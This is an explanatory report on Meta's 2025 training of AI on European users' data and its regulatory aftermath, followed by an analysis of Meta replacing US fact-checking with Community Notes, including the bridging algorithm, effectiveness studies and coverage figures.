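Hamburg's commissioner, who supervises Meta locally in Germany, changed his position twice. In 2024 his office had argued that language models do not contain personal data. According to Pesch's sources, he abandoned that view at the Cologne hearing and announced that he would try to stop the training. Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that he wanted to block the training for German users for at least three months. On 27 May he dropped the plan in favour of a consistent European approach.

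He disagreed with the court less than this suggests. According to the judgment, he accepted that Meta's purpose was legitimate and that, in principle, it needed the data. But he thought users could have expected this use of their data only from 27 May 2025, almost a year later than the court's date. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, was more hostile to the decision, which she called "unbelievable".

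A Dutch foundation, SOMI, made another attempt in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. On 12 August 2025 the court there dismissed its application because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

### The position in late 2026

noyb does not appear to have sued Meta over the training. It launched its first collective redress project, a type of group claim for compensation, in 2025, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, but nothing appears to connect that project with Meta's AI. Some later coverage is misleading on this. Sina's *Meta(META.US)因使用个人数据训练AI模型收到欧盟11起投诉* (2026), dated July 2026, presents the 11 complaints of June 2024 as if they were new.

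The DPC had also ordered Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. Neither appears to have published it. According to Pesch's sources, the DPC did not plan to open formal proceedings before October, and it does not appear to have announced any since. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the safeguards that helped Meta in court have worked.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's September report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies consult the regulator before they launch a product. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, adds that the DPC believes it has secured significant improvements in compliance and expects more cases about AI agents. This fits what happened with Meta, where the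 DPC obtained changes without ruling on the legal basis. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on 4 December, the DPC said it had spent recent weeks discussing agents and related training with several global technology companies.

Reform of the GDPR has not settled the matter either. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Freshfields welcomed it as a step towards legal clarity, citing a provision that would let AI developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. That provision would not cover ordinary chatbot training. The package's changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the GDPR changes do not appear to have become law by early December. Even if they do, they would not automatically make what Meta did in 2025 lawful.

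### How Meta compares with other companies

Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) reported that LinkedIn, like Meta, used Europeans' data to train AI in 2025, relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis and letting users opt out. Both companies resumed a practice that European regulators had stopped a year earlier.

Some competitors gave people less warning than Meta did. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that its AI, Grok, was training on their posts by default, and LinkedIn reportedly started training before it had updated its privacy policy. Pesch, who criticizes the court, concedes that Meta's advance notice and objection form gave users more control than its rivals did.

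noyb's comparison with OpenAI and Mistral is less damaging to Meta than it first appears. AI developers commonly collect text from the open web, where people may have no account through which a company could notify them. The Cologne court considered that method more intrusive than Meta's, because the safeguards Meta had introduced would not apply. Meta has used web data too, however, and HmbBfDI notes that people who want to object to that must fill in a separate form and supply supporting documents.

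## What was lost when Meta ended fact-checking in the United States?

In April 2025, Meta replaced independent fact-checking of Americans' posts with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Americans lost a program that could label every copy it found of a false claim and limit how far those copies spread. Notes can appear on some posts that fact-checkers could not rate, but an outside test on Instagram suggests that they miss nearly all the claims that professionals choose to correct.

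### How the old program worked

Meta started its fact-checking program in 2016, and its partners included the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Fact-checkers chose posts from queues of suspect material and gave priority to claims that were "timely, trending and consequential", according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026. Meta set up the board to review its decisions about content.

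A fact-checker could rate a post "false", "altered" or "partly false". Meta then labelled the post and notified its author, who could appeal the rating. Meta could also show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advertisement. Opinions and politicians' own statements were exempt.

Software did much of the labelling. Once fact-checkers had debunked a claim, Meta's systems looked for copies and labelled those too, as Mündges (2026) explains in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he has a stake in the dispute. A serious weakness of the program was that fact-checkers never got to the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues, as the Oversight Board had found in an earlier opinion.

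### Meta's reasons, and the political ones

Zuckerberg announced the change on 7 January 2025 in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025). He argued that governments and traditional media had pushed for more and more censorship, that fact-checkers were too politically biased, and that Meta's moderation made too many mistakes. He wanted to return to the company's "roots around free expression". Meta began testing notes in March and ended the American fact-checking program on 7 April.

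Many people believed the complaint about bias. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites an American survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. Distrust on that scale can make even accurate labels less effective, but it doesn't show that the ratings were wrong.

The complaint about mistakes applies less to fact-checkers. They and their supporters reply that Meta set the penalties for a bad rating. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, reminded the Oversight Board in *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) that fact-checkers never removed posts or punished accounts. If Meta thought the penalties were too harsh, it could have dropped them and kept the labels.

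There is also evidence of a political motive. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst. Donald Trump had won the presidency two months earlier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Brendan Carr, the incoming chair of the Federal Communications Commission, sent Meta a letter a few weeks before the announcement. Carr accused the company of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and warned that the government might review its moderation.

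In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) calls the decision a "sop to the Trump administration". He helped start the fact-checking program in 2016, when he directed the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, by contrast praises the changes as support for a culture of freer expression, including Meta's work with the Trump administration against foreign censorship (*Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, 2025).

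Politics probably influenced the decision, given the timing and Zuckerberg's remark about the elections. But his argument may still have been sincere. He had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University five years earlier, when Meta was expanding its use of fact-checkers.

### How a Community Note gets published

The Oversight Board describes the process on Meta's platforms as follows.

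1. A user applies to become a contributor. Applicants must be over 18, have an account more than six months old, and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta admits them from a waiting list, gradually and at random.
2. A contributor writes a note on a public post and adds a link to a supporting source.
3. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful" and pick a reason.
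4. An algorithm works out whether enough people who usually disagree with each other found the note helpful.
5. If the note passes the threshold and follows Meta's rules, Meta shows it as a banner at the bottom of the post. Readers tap the banner to see the full note.

For two weeks after that, further ratings can still take the note down. The post keeps its normal reach, and its author gets no penalty. But when the board wrote its opinion, the author could not appeal against a note.

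Meta told the board that it built its system on the open-source algorithm of X, formerly Twitter. Like X, Meta infers people's viewpoints entirely from how they have rated earlier notes. Meta has not given its exact threshold, so the formula and numbers below come from the version that Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter published in 2022. Meta's settings may differ.

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. It predicts each rating like this:

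**predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)**

- μ is the general average, which reflects how readily raters call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this particular rater.
- i_n is the note's broad appeal. This number alone decides whether the note appears.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

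The software adjusts these values to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. It also penalizes large values, five times more heavily for μ, i_u and i_n than for the viewpoints. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note scores high for broad appeal only if people with different viewpoints like it. Twitter showed notes that scored at least 0.40.

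Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Fifteen lean left, with a viewpoint of +1, and five lean right, with a viewpoint of −1. The general average is 0.3, and every rater has a leniency of 0. The example leaves out the penalties for simplicity.

| | Left: "helpful" | Right: "helpful" | Total | Note's viewpoint | Broad appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 16 of 20 | +0.4 | 0.3 | Hidden |
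| Note B | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 16 of 20 | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 for a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 for one on the right, which match the shares of each side that found the note helpful. For Note B, it gives 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8 for everyone. Each note got 16 votes out of 20, but only Note B appears, because much of Note A's support came from people who shared its viewpoint.

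This prevents a large group from putting notes on its opponents' posts by sheer numbers, but it also means an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes the facts in it. The formula includes no measure of accuracy and no definition of "left" or "right". An expert told the board that if contributors in some country disagreed mainly about memes or a football star, the algorithm would treat that as the division to bridge.

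People do learn from the notes that pass. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022 and showed some of them tweets with notes that the algorithm had scored highly. Those users were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than users who saw it without a note, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

### How much labels and notes slow a false post

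Fact-checks can work very well when people see them alongside the false claim. *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) reports an experiment during the 2019 European elections in which a random sample of French Facebook users saw false statements by a far-right party. Those who also received a fact-check shared the statements about 45% less.

The effect is smaller in ordinary use. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes a study led from Sciences Po, a university in Paris. One researcher spent 18 months in AFP's French fact-checking unit and collected data on 944 false stories. The team compared stories that AFP checked with similar ones it did not check, and found that fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%. Part of this reduction may have come from users' own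 choices rather than Meta's penalties, which supports the idea that Meta could have kept labels without demotion.

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts on X from 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that never did. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by 45.7%. But over the post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.4% and views by 5.7%, because much of the spread had happened before the note appeared.

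These percentages measure different things on different platforms, so they can't show which system works better on a single post. But they suggest that neither a fact-check nor a note has much effect on a post that has already spread. How many false posts get a correction, and how soon, matters more.

Notes on X are often late, and many never get a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time a post has had half its eventual attention. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours before that note gets a verdict. Almost 88% of the notes on health posts never collected enough votes for a verdict.

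The Oversight Board cites the 2024 riots that followed a knife attack in Southport, England. At the height of the riots, five high-profile accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times on X, and only one of those posts received a note.

### How much Meta's notes cover

In September 2026, Meta reported that its Community Notes system had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes in the United States, and that over 200 million people there had seen a note in July. A year earlier, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*, Meta had said that only 6% of the notes people wrote were published. That is close to the rate on X.

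Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with fact-check labels in the European Union, where Meta still uses fact-checkers. Meta reported labels on 49.34 million pieces of content there in 2025. The EU is a larger market, but that cannot explain an almost thousandfold difference. Mündges attributes the difference mainly to the automatic labelling of copies. With Community Notes, contributors have to write and rate a new note for each copy of a false post.

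A Meta spokesperson, however, told Mantzarlis that on a given day the company labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the American fact-checking program. Both claims can be true only if they rely on different counts. Fifty thousand notes over some 17 months is about 100 a day, while the EU figure is about 135,000 a day. Meta's comparison therefore probably leaves out the copies that its software used to label, and those copies accounted for most of the old program's reach.

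Mantzarlis also tested whether notes appear on the posts that professional fact-checkers consider worth correcting. Of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, 3.0% had notes, compared with 20.5% of the X posts that AFP had debunked. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

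Meta replied that its program was new compared with X's and needed time. Contributors may also have been correcting other things, including politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not rate. The ability to correct those posts is a gain. But the test is the best direct evidence of what Americans lost, because it used claims that a former Meta partner had already shown to be false.

Some of the loss falls on people outside the United States. Mündges points out that users in other countries do not see American notes, and that Meta discourages fact-checkers in those countries from labelling posts by foreign publishers. A false post from an American publisher can therefore reach a reader in Germany or Brazil with neither a note nor a fact-checker's label.

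### Do Americans now see more false content?

The published evidence doesn't settle what was lost. The Oversight Board wrote in March 2026 that it could not analyse the successes, failures or impact of Meta's notes because Meta had given it only high-level figures, in confidence. Mantzarlis counted corrections, so his test does not show whether false posts became more common.

Meta's enforcement reports measure content that breaks its rules, such as violence and harassment, so they leave out most false posts, which break no rule. In its reply to the board, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta confirmed that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with elections.

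Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while the amount of rule-breaking content stayed largely unchanged in most areas. But bullying and harassment increased, and violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the cut in mistakes had reached more than 75%.

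If Meta's own figures are right, many people kept posts or accounts that Meta would once have wrongly removed. But Meta also relaxed its rules and automated enforcement in January 2025, and those changes explain the improvement better than the end of fact-checking does. Meta has since moved to half-yearly reports, starting in March with its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so outsiders now get the figures less often.

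### What continues outside the United States

Meta kept fact-checking in other countries. The Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed its fact-checking partners' contracts for 2026 but with less money. The cut could also hurt Community Notes, since published notes on X often cite fact-checkers.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Contributors can write and rate notes, but the public cannot see them, and fact-checking continues during the test. Meta hopes notes will become its standard way of adding context, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). It plans to start moving away from fact-checking in these countries once it is confident that notes work.

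The board had advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of countries with repressive governments, organised disinformation networks or continuing crises, at least until it could show that its safeguards worked. It also urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. In Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), the IFCN objects that the 16 countries in the test include Nicaragua, which detains political dissidents, and Venezuela, which has long been unstable. Meta answered only that it had made no changes to fact-checking "at this time".

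### Which parts of the decision bear on AI

Meta prefers adding context to a post over limiting its reach, which is a defensible view about speech and fits Zuckerberg's later argument for spreading power among users. The Oversight Board, which criticised much else, welcomed the fact that notes do not restrict what people say. EFF (2025), an American digital rights organisation, supported moves towards free expression whatever Meta's motives, but also listed fact-checking as a tool companies can use without censorship. On its own, this view of speech is weak evidence of how carefully Meta would test AI models.

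Political pressure is more relevant because governments may want AI companies to release models sooner or drop protections that officials dislike. A company that changes its safeguards after an election might do the same with its AI. But the evidence for this is circumstantial, and ending a program that Zuckerberg already disliked is easier than giving up a safeguard he believes in.

The strongest point against Meta is that it announced the end of fact-checking two months before it began testing notes as a replacement, and ended the program about three weeks after the tests began. Meta told the Oversight Board that its checks before the American launch consisted of reviewing academic research, mainly on X's notes. In November 2025, seven months after the switch, it still described its notes program as at an "early stage of product development". X's experience gave Meta some evidence to rely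 on, but research on X had already shown that notes often came too late.

Meta could also have reversed this decision by rehiring the fact-checkers if notes had failed, but it may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous AI model. In Latin America, Meta is now testing notes before it removes anything, which is a clear improvement. But Mündges points out that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.
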